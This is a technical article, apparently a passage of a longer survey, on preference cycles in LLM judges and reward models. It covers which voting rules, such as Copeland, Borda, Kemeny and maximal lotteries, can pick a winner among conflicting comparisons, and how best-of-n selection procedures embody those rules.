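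As reported earlier, the share of responses that belonged to a cyclic group fell from 64% to 51%. Those figures are averages over five question sets, including those that a judge hadn't trained on. On the sets used for training, the share fell from 60% to 47%. Learning from conflicting verdicts evidently makes a judge less consistent.

The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Agreement with human raters rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points, or about four of the roughly 650 questions in the human data. Nothing suggests that the dropped verdicts contained useful information about human choices, but a rise this small can't show that most of them were errors. The human data also have only two responses per question, so they can't show whether people would have produced the same cycles.

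### Cycles in the preferences of a group

Cycles can reflect real preferences, because a group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose that in the bread example a third of users care only about accuracy, a third only about clarity, and a third only about brevity. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No user has made a mistake, and asking more users from the same population would confirm the cycle.

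No scalar reward model can represent these preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu et al.) proves that, when no pair is tied, a scalar reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle.

The absence of cycles is enough because we can then assign scores one response at a time. If we start with any response and keep moving to one that beats it, we can't return to one we've already visited, so we must end at a response that nothing beats. We give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

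The paper also proves that if there are no ties, any cycle of more than three responses implies a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. A developer who has compared every pair therefore only needs to check triples for cycles.

The paper's next result concerns how often cycles occur. Suppose there are at least three labelers, each with a strict ranking of all $n$ responses. If every labeler draws a ranking independently and all rankings are equally likely, then

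$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. As the number of responses grows, a cycle becomes nearly certain.

Three labelers can rank three responses in 216 combinations, and 12 of these, or 1 in 18, produce a majority cycle. If all combinations are equally likely and $n$ responses are split into separate groups of three, the chance that no group has a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$, so the chance of a cycle is at least 43% with 30 responses and over 99% with 300. The true chances are higher because this count ignores triples that mix members of different groups. With eight responses, about three triples would be cyclic on average.

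Purely random rankings are unrealistic, so the paper extends the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight, $\lambda$. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each later choice the same way from the remaining responses. The weights must stay between two fixed limits as the number of responses grows, so no response can become overwhelmingly better than the rest.

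Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen labeler prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\ln \lambda$ as the score. The population's preferences are therefore transitive whenever the weights differ, and a scalar reward model could represent them. Cycles appear because a small panel is an imperfect sample of the population. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, a large enough panel would recover the right order. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect cycles in small sets of labels, but not in the population's preferences.

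Cycles like the one among the three groups of bread users don't depend on sampling. According to the same paper, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle, if all divisions are equally likely. Real users may be more or less divided than this assumes.

### Does this apply to a single judge?

The theorem can't apply directly to a single judge because it assumes that each labeler has a strict ranking, and one such labeler produces no cycles. A judge could still reproduce a group's cyclic preferences if its training data contained them. A judge's criteria could also act like labelers, as in the original bread example.

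Whether criteria produce cycles depends on how the judge combines them. One of the prompts in *Voting with the Graph*, which had a cycle rate of 6.7%, gives the judge five criteria with these weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 30% |
| Structure and format | 25% |
| Clarity | 20% |
| Engagement | 15% |
| Handling of ambiguity | 10% |

A judge that scored each response on every criterion and added up the weighted scores could never produce a cycle, but a judge that gives each criterion's whole weight to the response that does better on it can. Suppose the responses rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on both structure and ambiguity; and C, A, B on both clarity and engagement. Then A beats B by 65% to 35%, B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A by 70% to 30%. This prompt has the judge assess five criteria, whereas the noise model's developers argue that cycles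 usually indicate random error when a judge assesses a single dimension.

The measured cycle rates could come from either judge errors or real preferences. If three equally weighted criteria ranked responses independently, 1 in 18 triples (5.6%) would be cyclic. Real criteria probably tend to agree, since a good answer is often both accurate and clear, and this would lower the rate. Conflicting criteria could therefore produce the few percent or less found in practice, but a small rate of random reversals would explain it equally well.

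### Models that can represent cycles

Some researchers take real cycles as their starting point and build judges that can represent them. The clock-hand judge described earlier is the two-dimensional case of the General Preference Model, by Zhang and colleagues. If $v(y)$ is the vector for response $y$, the model scores a pair as follows:

$$s(y, y') = v(y)^\top W\, v(y'), \qquad P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(s(y,y')\big)$$

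The matrix $W$ is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. As a result, $s(y,y') = -s(y',y)$, so the model's preferences don't depend on which response comes first. In two dimensions, the matrix and the score are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s(y,y') = v_2 v_1' - v_1 v_2'$$

For the rock-paper-scissors pattern of hands at twelve, four and eight, the coordinates are A = (0, 1), B = (0.87, −0.5) and C = (−0.87, −0.5). The three scores are then

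$$s(A,B) = (1)(0.87) - (0)(-0.5) = 0.87$$

$$s(B,C) = (-0.5)(-0.87) - (0.87)(-0.5) = 0.87$$

$$s(C,A) = (-0.5)(0) - (-0.87)(1) = 0.87$$

Each response beats the next with about 70% probability, which completes the cycle. The same formula can also represent an ordinary ranking. If each vector is $(1, r)$, where $r$ is the response's score, then $s(y,y') = r - r'$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

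Larger versions use several pairs of dimensions, weight each pair according to the prompt, and add up their contributions. With enough dimensions, the model can reproduce any table of pairwise preferences, including one whose cycles are all judge errors. A good fit to a cycle therefore doesn't show whether the cycle is an error or a real preference.

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50–63% for a Bradley-Terry model. A scalar model such as Bradley-Terry can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, or 67%. The test shows that the General Preference Model can learn cycles when they are present, but because the researchers constructed the cycles,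 it doesn't measure how often they occur naturally.

Huang and colleagues point out that the General Preference Model can struggle to represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. A two-dimensional model can't represent one at all. Its responses are like hands on a clock, where each hand beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. Hands at twelve, four and eight form a cycle, but no fourth hand can beat all three because they don't fit within half a turn. Huang and colleagues prove that the model can represent some cycle together with a response that beats all its members if and only if it has more than two dimensions. But for any fixed number of dimensions, there is also some cycle for which the model can't represent such a response.

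The ordinary score in their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model solves this problem:

$$s(y,y') = \big[r(y) - r(y')\big] + v(y)^\top W\, v(y')$$

In the bread example, suppose A, B and C each have a score of 0 and keep their places on the clock. If the fourth answer, D, has a score of 2, it beats each of them with at least 73% probability, because the cyclic term can't fall below −1. A, B and C still form a cycle. The same method works for any cycle if the difference in scores can outweigh the cyclic term. The trained model limits its scores to a fixed range, so in practice the guarantee depends on how wide that range is.

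A scalar score is a special case of the General Preference Model, so the hybrid is equivalent to a larger General Preference Model with some dimensions reserved for a ranking. Huang and colleagues' theorem therefore describes a weakness of fixed-size models that can be fixed by adding dimensions. In a test with constructed cycles and one dominant response per prompt, the hybrid learned faster and reached higher accuracy than a four-dimensional General Preference Model. A two-dimensional version failed to learn the cycles.

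### Do better benchmark scores show that real cycles exist?

On natural data the improvements are smaller. Huang and colleagues trained the models on about 80,000 preference pairs, starting from two small language models, Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models' average scores on RewardBench 2 were as follows.

| Judge | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
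| General Preference Model, 2 dimensions | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference Model, 4 dimensions | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, 2 dimensions plus a score | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, 4 dimensions plus a score | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The better hybrid beats Bradley-Terry by 1.70 points on Gemma-2B and 0.85 points on Llama-3.1-8B. The results table has no error bars, and small design changes shift the scores by similar amounts. Removing the component that adjusts the cyclic term to the prompt lowered the best Gemma-2B score by 1.14 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing a constraint on vector length from the larger hybrid raised its score to 71.25, above the best result in the table.

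The gains are also uneven. The better Llama-3.1-8B hybrid scored 3.8 points higher than Bradley-Terry on factuality but 4.4 points lower on mathematics. Huang and colleagues emphasise the section on ties, where several answers are equally correct. The percentages reported for that section are all consistent with a total of 102 items. If that is the total, the improvement over Bradley-Terry is two items on Gemma-2B and one on Llama-3.1-8B.

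Even a large and reliable gain wouldn't show that real cycles exist, because the benchmark's correct answers contain none. Outside the ties section, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so a scalar model could in principle get every item right. The original RewardBench tests only pairs, which can't form a cycle. Zhang and colleagues still report gains on it, from 74.85 to 82.29 for Gemma-2B and from 90.56 to 91.90 for Llama-3.1-8B. The extra dimensions must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the judge easier to train or more flexible.

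Huang and colleagues accept that the hybrid's cyclic term may also contain some transitive information, which an ordinary ranking could represent. In theory, the term is purely cyclic only if the response vectors average to zero. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1.

A judge can even need a cyclic term when its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, each with 73% probability, which corresponds to a score of 1 for each pair. The theory behind the hybrid gives each response its average score against the whole set, including itself, and assigns whatever is left to the cyclic term. The averages are 2/3 for A, 0 for B and −2/3 for C:

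| Pair | Judge's score | Explained by the averages | Left for the cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A over C | 1 | 4/3 | −1/3 |

The remainders form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though the judge clearly ranks A first and C last. A cyclic term can therefore improve predictions simply because the strengths of the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

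### Tests that would separate errors from preferences

Repeating each comparison would show how many cycles come from random variation. If a judge independently reverses 5% of its verdicts, taking the majority of five calls would reduce the share of cyclic triples from 4.75% to about 0.1%. Cycles based on strong preferences would remain. The sampling temperature needs to be above zero, because at zero, the setting in Xu and colleagues' experiments, a judge will mostly repeat its answer.

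When three responses are equally good, the majority verdict on each pair is random however many calls the developer makes, so a quarter of such triples would still form cycles. A better test is to find cycles with one set of calls and then repeat those comparisons with a second set. A cycle of random verdicts would reappear in the same direction only one time in eight, while one made of strong preferences would nearly always reappear.

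Each set of calls should also present every pair in both orders, and the developer should count only the cycles in which all three preferences stay the same when the order is swapped. Comparing triples that are equally close in quality but differ in how much the order affects the judgments could show whether position bias caused the other cycles. This would address the main weakness in the GPT-4-Turbo evidence, where close comparisons and position bias occur together.

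Comparing different judges might expose a mistake that one judge makes every time, which repeated calls to that judge can't do. Suppose two judges share the same underlying ranking and each independently reverses 5% of its verdicts. When one produces a cycle, the other would produce the same cycle about 4% of the time. A much higher figure would point to shared criteria or biases. Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges in this way, and they already have verdicts from five models on the same benchmark.

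Asking the judge about each criterion separately would test whether conflicting criteria cause the cycle. If they do, the judge in the bread example should rank the answers consistently on accuracy, on clarity and on brevity, and its overall verdicts should follow the majority of the three. If a developer then tells the judge that accuracy matters more than everything else combined, the cycle should disappear and leave the ranking A, B, C. If the separate verdicts also contain cycles, or don't predict the overall ones, error is the more likely explanation.

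None of these tests shows whether people share the judge's preferences. To find out, the same people would need to compare all three pairs in each cyclic triple without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they mostly agree on one ranking, at least one of the judge's verdicts is wrong by human standards. If each person is consistent but the majority preferences form the same cycle, the judge may be reflecting a real division among users. If individual people produce the cycle, and do so again on another day, that would be the strongest evidence that it isn't just an error by the judge.

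Human raters also make mistakes, and *ELSPR* cites an agreement rate of only 65.7% between annotators. The study would therefore need several raters per triple and a comparison group of equally close triples that the judge ranked consistently. If people produced cycles just as often in the comparison group, their cycles would not be evidence that the judge's cycles reflect real preferences.

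## Which rules can choose a winner when comparisons conflict?

An aggregation rule turns a judge's comparisons into a winner, a ranking or a lottery that assigns each response a probability of being selected. Most of the rules below agree when one response beats all the others, but differ when the leading responses form a cycle. This is mainly because some rules count only wins, while others also weigh the strength of each preference.

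Suppose a judge compares four answers to the question about bread dough. A, B and C form a cycle as before, but D is now a weak answer that loses to all three. Each number below is the probability that the judge prefers the row's answer to the column's.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | – | 0.70 |
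| D | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | – |

The margin of a win is the winner's probability minus the loser's. Within the cycle, A beats B by 0.10, B beats C by 0.80, and C beats A by 0.20.

### Rules that only count wins

The top cycle is the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. Here it is {A, B, C}, because all three beat D and any smaller group would include a response that loses to one outside the group. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) gives an equivalent test, in which a response belongs to the top cycle if you can reach every other response from it by following arrows from winner to loser.

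The uncovered set is stricter than the top cycle and contains the responses that no other response covers. One response covers another if it beats that response and everything that response beats. In the example, the uncovered set is again {A, B, C}. If the judge instead preferred D to A, following the arrows could lead from any response to any other, so the top cycle would contain all four. C would still cover D, because C beats D and also beats A, the only response that D beats.

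The Copeland rule selects the response with the most wins. A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, so A, B and C tie. A Copeland winner is always in the uncovered set, since a response that covered it would have at least one more win.

No rule that uses only the direction of each comparison can break this tie fairly. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the comparison graph unchanged, so a rule that ignores names has to treat the three alike. Brandt's *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008) makes the general point that such rules must select every candidate when the whole graph has this kind of symmetry.

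### Rules that weigh each preference

The Borda rule adds up each response's probabilities of winning. The sums are 1.55 for A, 2.30 for B, 1.40 for C and 0.75 for D, so B wins. Dividing by the number of opponents gives the Borda score, which is 77% for B. B loses narrowly to A, but its two large wins more than make up for that loss.

Another rule, which voting theorists call minimax or maximin, selects the response whose worst defeat is smallest. B wins again because its only defeat is by 0.10, while the worst defeats of A, C and D are by 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90. In other cases, though, this rule can select a response that loses every comparison. Suppose the three preferences in the cycle were all 60%, and A, B and C each beat D with a preference of 55%. D would then win because it would have the smallest worst defeat.

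Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, proposes a rule that avoids this problem. It chooses the candidate with the most wins and, if several tie, the one among them with the smallest defeat. In the example, A, B and C tie for the most wins, and the rule chooses B. Holliday designed the rule for political elections with four or five finalists. With three candidates and no ties, many rules elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the candidate with the smallest defeat. With four or more candidates, these rules can choose different winners, so the choice of rule can affect which response is selected when developers sample 8 or 16.

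The Kemeny rule produces a full ranking by choosing the order whose overruled comparisons have the smallest total margin. As before, three orders each overrule only one comparison in the cycle, but the margins of those comparisons now differ.

| Order | Preference it overrules | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A, D | A over B | 0.10 |
| A, B, C, D | C over A | 0.20 |
| C, A, B, D | B over C | 0.80 |

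The Kemeny order is therefore B, C, A, D. If the judge gave only the direction of each preference, the three orders would tie. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) gives the original definition, in which each voter submits a ranking and the rule chooses the order that disagrees with the voters' rankings on the fewest pairs in total. Minimising the overruled margins gives the same result.

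Borda and Kemeny choose the same winner here. Kemeny places C second because C beats A head-to-head, but Borda places A second because C does much worse against B than A does.

### The maximal lottery

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that no single response can beat it on average, and so no other lottery can either. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, explain it using a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice, and whoever has the preferred response receives the margin from the opponent. The maximal lottery is the best way to randomise in this game, just as choosing each option a third of the time is the best way to play rock-paper-scissors. A maximal lottery always exists and is almost always unique.

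In the example, D gets no probability because it loses to all three of the others. Let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities of the rest. The lottery must not lose on average to A, B or C, which gives three conditions:

$$\text{against A: } 0.20\,p_C - 0.10\,p_B \ge 0$$

$$\text{against B: } 0.10\,p_A - 0.80\,p_C \ge 0$$

$$\text{against C: } 0.80\,p_B - 0.20\,p_A \ge 0$$

These simplify to $p_B \le 2p_C$, $p_A \ge 8p_C$ and $p_A \le 4p_B$. Together they form a chain that begins and ends with the same quantity:

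$$8p_C \le p_A \le 4p_B \le 8p_C$$

All the terms must therefore be equal, so the probabilities are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. The lottery selects A 73% of the time, B 18% and C 9%. On average, it ties with A, B and C and beats D by a margin of 0.35.

In any three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a share proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets the largest share because B beats C so heavily. The Borda rule, the Kemeny rule and the smallest worst defeat all chose B, but a lottery that mostly selected B would lose to A, the only response that beats B. The maximal lottery protects against being beaten, but a response drawn from it has an average Borda score of 56%, compared with 77% for B.

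The lottery is also sensitive to small changes in close comparisons. If A's probability of beating B fell from 55% to just above 50%, A's share would rise to 80%. If it fell below 50%, B would beat every other response and B's share would jump to 100%. The Borda rule, the Kemeny rule and the smallest worst defeat would choose B whether the probability was just above or just below 50%. The lottery's sensitivity is a practical weakness because judges probably make most of their errors in close comparisons.

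*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) traces maximal lotteries to work by Kreweras in 1965 and by Fishburn in 1984. Kreweras's version uses only the direction of each preference, so every win counts the same. The bipartisan set contains the responses that this version selects with positive probability. In the example, it selects A, B and C with probability one third each.

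Some people may object to choosing a response by chance. Brandl and colleagues argue that lotteries suit decisions that people make often, because the results average out. That argument covers a developer who selects from thousands of candidate sets, but not a user who asks one question and gets a single draw. The objection is weaker in training, because a language model's policy is already a lottery over responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats the policy as the lottery in this way.

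### What each rule needs from the judge

The top cycle, the uncovered set, the Copeland rule and the bipartisan set only need the judge to name the better response in each pair. The Borda rule, the smallest worst defeat, the Kemeny rule and the maximal lottery also use the strength of each preference. If the judge outputs only a letter for each pair, every margin is the same size, and these four rules have no extra information to use. The Borda sums become 2, 2, 2 and 0, the same as the Copeland scores.

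A developer can get probabilities by reading how likely the judge was to produce each letter. Wang and colleagues found that when the judge reasons first, its verdicts become nearly certain, which makes these probabilities less useful. The developer can instead repeat each comparison and count the verdicts, but this takes many calls. If the judge prefers A 55% of the time, an estimate from 100 calls has a standard error of about five percentage points, so it can't reliably show whether A or B wins. Comparing eight responses with 100 calls per pair would take 2,800 calls.

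The probabilities also need to be on the right scale. Suppose a more confident judge had the same preferences but cubed the odds of each verdict, turning 55% into 65%, 60% into 77% and 90% into 99.9%. The maximal lottery would change from 73%, 18% and 9% to 54%, 30% and 16%. B would still have the highest Borda sum, but C would overtake A for second place. Choosing the response with the smallest worst defeat is more robust, because it depends only on the order of the margins, which any such rescaling preserves.

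### Condorcet winners, duplicates and combined data

The Copeland rule always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, because no other candidate can win every comparison. The Condorcet winner also has no defeats and comes first in the Kemeny order, and the maximal lottery selects it with probability 1. The Borda rule may not select it, as Condorcet pointed out.

Suppose A's probability of beating C in the example rises from 40% to 51%. A now beats every other response, so every rule except Borda selects it. Borda does not, because A's sum is only 1.66, while B's is still 2.30.

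The better choice depends on how reliable the close wins are. If 51% and 55% reflect reliable majorities among users, A would win a vote against any other response. If those wins could easily be errors, they should get little weight, as they do under the Borda rule.

Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner disagree less often than the cycle rate might suggest, because many cycles occur lower in the ranking. Take the judge from the earlier noise model, which has a settled order of $n$ responses and reverses each verdict with probability $e$. The response in place $i$ beats all the others if the judge reverses its comparisons with the $i-1$ better responses and none of those with the $n-i$ worse ones. The chance of a Condorcet winner is therefore

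$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,i-1}(1-e)^{\,n-i}$$

If each comparison has a 5% chance of being reversed, 65% of sets of eight responses contain a cycle, but only 26% lack a Condorcet winner. For sets of four, the figures are 14% and 9.5%.

Samples from one model can be nearly identical, which raises a different problem. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) treats responses as duplicates, or clones, if every voter ranks them next to each other, so they all compare in the same way with any response outside the group. A rule is cloning-consistent if adding duplicates of one response never changes the probability of selecting any of the others. A stronger property, composition-consistency, also requires the rule to divide the group's total probability among the duplicates as it would if they were the only candidates.

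Population-consistency requires that if a rule allows the same lottery for two separate groups of voters, it must also allow that lottery for the two groups combined. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares rules on these properties for the related task of ranking AI systems across many tasks.

| Rule | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Cloning-consistent | Population-consistent |
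|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny | Yes | No | No |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Brandl and Brandt prove that the maximal lottery is the only rule that is both population-consistent and composition-consistent, given a few mild conditions and an unlimited supply of possible candidates. They also prove that no rule without randomness can be both population-consistent and cloning-consistent, so a developer who wants both of these properties has to use a randomized rule.

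These theorems assume that each voter has a ranking, but a judge's preferences may not match those of any group of such voters. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the shares of voters who hold each preference can add up to at most 2. In the example, the judge's probabilities add up to 0.55 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 2.05. The rules still work because they need only the table of probabilities. Halving every margin would give probabilities that a group of voters could produce, without changing any rule's result.

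### Computing time and the number of comparisons

Once the comparisons are available, the Copeland and Borda rules only require addition. Finding a maximal lottery means solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The Kemeny rule is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of candidates grows. Two papers from 2026, *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, prove that it is NP-hard even with only three rankings to combine.

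Cycles make the best order hard to find. Without cycles, the best order is the one that agrees with every comparison. Small candidate sets are easy even with cycles, because a computer can check every possible order. Eight responses, for example, have 40,320.

Sixteen responses can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, but a program can find the best order without checking each one. Whichever response comes first, the rest must be in their own best order, so the program can order small groups first and use those results to order larger ones. For $n$ responses there are $2^n$ groups, or 65,536 when $n$ is 16. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) uses this method for a more general version of the problem. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) reports exact solutions for real data with up to 30 candidates.

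For most developers, running the judge costs far more than applying the rule. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2018) proves that finding all the Copeland winners can require all $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, because a single missing result can change which responses have the most wins. The number of comparisons needed to find the top cycle, the uncovered set or the bipartisan set also grows with $n^2$ in the worst case.

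A Condorcet winner is much cheaper to find. It takes at most

$$2n - \lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor - 2$$

comparisons to identify one or to show that none exists. With eight responses, a knockout takes seven comparisons and leaves one possible Condorcet winner, since every other response has lost. That response has already faced three opponents, so four more comparisons settle the matter. The total is 11 instead of 28, and for 16 responses it is 26 instead of 120.

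A developer could therefore look for a Condorcet winner first and run the remaining comparisons only if there isn't one. Dey also shows that all the win-counting rules above need fewer comparisons when the top cycle is small. A Borda score is an average, so a developer can also save comparisons by estimating it from each response's results against a few random opponents.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

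Pairwise preferences show which response people prefer but not how strongly. If 51% of users slightly prefer one response and 49% strongly prefer another, selecting the majority's choice lowers average satisfaction. A rule's distortion measures this loss in the worst case, as the average utility of the best response divided by that of the response the rule selects. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

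Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate distortion for users who differ in their preferences. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes comparisons according to an individual Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{user prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y) - u(y')]\big)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably users choose what they like better. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.) With a very large number of comparisons, the distortion of the maximal lottery is

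$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove that the Copeland and Borda rules have a distortion of at most twice this amount. The table gives the bounds for three values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Chance that a user prefers a response worth 1 to one worth 0 | Maximal lottery | Copeland and Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
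| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The bounds get worse as users become more reliable. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain that this happens because perfectly reliable choices do not reveal how strong a preference is. When choices are noisy, a user with only a slight preference often picks the response they like less, so the vote shares contain some information about preference strength.

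The proof for the maximal lottery is short. For any two utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$2\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big) - 1 \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,u - k\,v, \qquad k = \frac{1-e^{-\beta}}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

The left side is the margin by which a user prefers a response worth $u$ to one worth $v$. If $u$ is the utility of a response drawn from the lottery and $v$ is the utility of the best response, averaging both sides over users and draws turns the left side into the lottery's margin against the best response. This margin can't be negative because nothing beats the lottery. If $W$ is the lottery's average utility and $W^*$ is the best response's, then $0 \le \frac{\beta}{2}W - kW^*$. Rearranging gives $W^*/W \le \beta/(2k)$, which is the formula above.

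The Copeland winner may lose to the best response, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. When it does lose, it still beats some response that beats the best one. Linking these two comparisons roughly doubles the bound. Alipour and Goyal show that this bound is nearly tight, using a cycle of three responses in which Copeland's distortion is close to $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large.

Alipour and Goyal use a similar cycle to show why randomness helps. Suppose three responses form a cycle with equal margins, but one has much lower average utility than the best. The comparisons look the same whichever of the three is the poor one. A non-random rule always selects the same label, so it selects the poor response in one of the three cases. Alipour and Goyal prove that, for large $\beta$, every non-random rule that uses only the winner of each comparison, or margins rounded to a fixed precision,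 has a distortion of at least about $\frac{5}{8}\beta$. The maximal lottery achieves about $\frac{1}{2}\beta$. The best possible distortion for non-random rules in general is still unknown.

Other researchers place raters and responses as points in a space, assume that each rater prefers the nearer response, and measure the total distance to the selected one. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, summarise and extend the results:

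| Type of rule | Worst-case ratio of distances |
|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 |
| Best non-random rule that uses the margins | Between 3.18 and 3.83 |
| Best random rule that uses only the arrows | 4 |
| Best random rule that uses the margins | 3 |

The maximal lottery achieves the ratio of 3 on average over draws. A single draw can be worse, but *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves that every response the lottery might select has a ratio below 8.13. The maximal lottery thus does better than Copeland on both kinds of distortion. Lin and Wang's results also show that knowing the margins improves the best guarantee.

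Typical losses may be much smaller than these bounds. Brodkey and colleagues simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees and tested Nash learning, the training method based on maximal lotteries. Its average distortion was 1.28 in the group it served worst. A version that accounted for each person's groups reduced this to 1.08.

Alipour and Goyal also point out that distortion is a ratio, although users compare responses by the difference in utility. If every user gives one response a utility of 0.10 and another 0.01, the second is ten times worse by this measure. Yet with $\beta = 5$ it would win 39% of comparisons against the first, and selecting it would lower each user's utility by only 0.09.

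The utility bounds apply to a judge only if its probabilities match the choices of some population of Bradley-Terry users. The judge in the four-response example doesn't meet this condition, because such users' preferences around a cycle can't add up to more than 2 either. For that judge, the bounds don't guarantee anything about real users' welfare under any of the rules.

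## Which rule does best-of-n selection apply?

In best-of-n sampling, the procedure for comparing responses determines the voting rule, which developers seldom choose explicitly. A sequential scan and a knockout bracket are among the procedures that need the fewest comparisons. Both always select a member of the top cycle if the judge is consistent, but which member they select depends on the order of the comparisons. Comparing every pair usually amounts to the Copeland or the Borda rule.

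The table applies the common procedures to the four-response example, in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. It assumes the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

| Procedure | Comparisons for n responses | For 8 responses | Selected in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential scan | n − 1 | 7 | Whichever of A, B and C comes last |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 | A, B or C, depending on the bracket |
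| Comparison with a fixed anchor | n − 1 | 7 | A, B or C, depending on the anchor |
| Swiss pairing | n/2 per round, for log₂ n rounds | 12 | A, B or C, depending on the first round |
| Round robin, counting wins | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | A, B and C tie |
| Round robin, averaging probabilities | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | B |

### The sequential scan

A sequential scan goes through a shuffled list of responses, compares each one with the current champion, and keeps the winner as champion. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for all its best-of-n tests with pairwise judges.

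This scan is the same procedure that Jiang and colleagues proposed in *LLM-Blender* to avoid comparing every pair. Their version runs each comparison in both orders and subtracts one confidence from the other, so it takes 2(n − 1) calls to the judge. The algorithm that Srivastava and colleagues print takes half as many, but it always shows the current champion first. A judge biased towards the first response would therefore favour the champion. If the bias were strong enough, the scan would return whichever response the shuffle put first.

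With a consistent judge, the scan returns whichever of A, B and C comes last, as in the three-way cycle described earlier. D's position does not affect the result.

### The knockout bracket

In a knockout, the developer pairs up the responses, and the winners advance to the next round until one is left. Each comparison eliminates one response, so a knockout also takes n − 1 comparisons. It is faster than a scan because the comparisons within a round can run at the same time. With 32 responses, a knockout finishes in five rounds, while a scan needs 31 comparisons in sequence.

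Several research groups have adopted the knockout format. *Reward Reasoning Model* draws new random pairs in every round. *PairJudge RM* (Yantao Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge for knockouts between solutions to mathematics problems, and reports large improvements over other reward models on the harder half of its test problems. *From What to Why* (2025) uses a knockout to reduce 5,000 candidate conditions for a chemical reaction to 50, with a panel of language-model agents voting on each match. This takes 4,950 matches instead of the about 12.5 million needed to compare every pair.

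In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) use five copies of a judge to decide each match. Each copy compares the two responses on one aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, and the response with more votes advances. Each copy sees the pair in both orders, and if its two answers disagree, the procedure picks its vote at random. A copy may also abstain. If the match is tied, the procedure picks the winner at random.

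Four responses allow three different brackets, and in the example each produces a different winner.

| First-round matches | First-round winners | Selected response |
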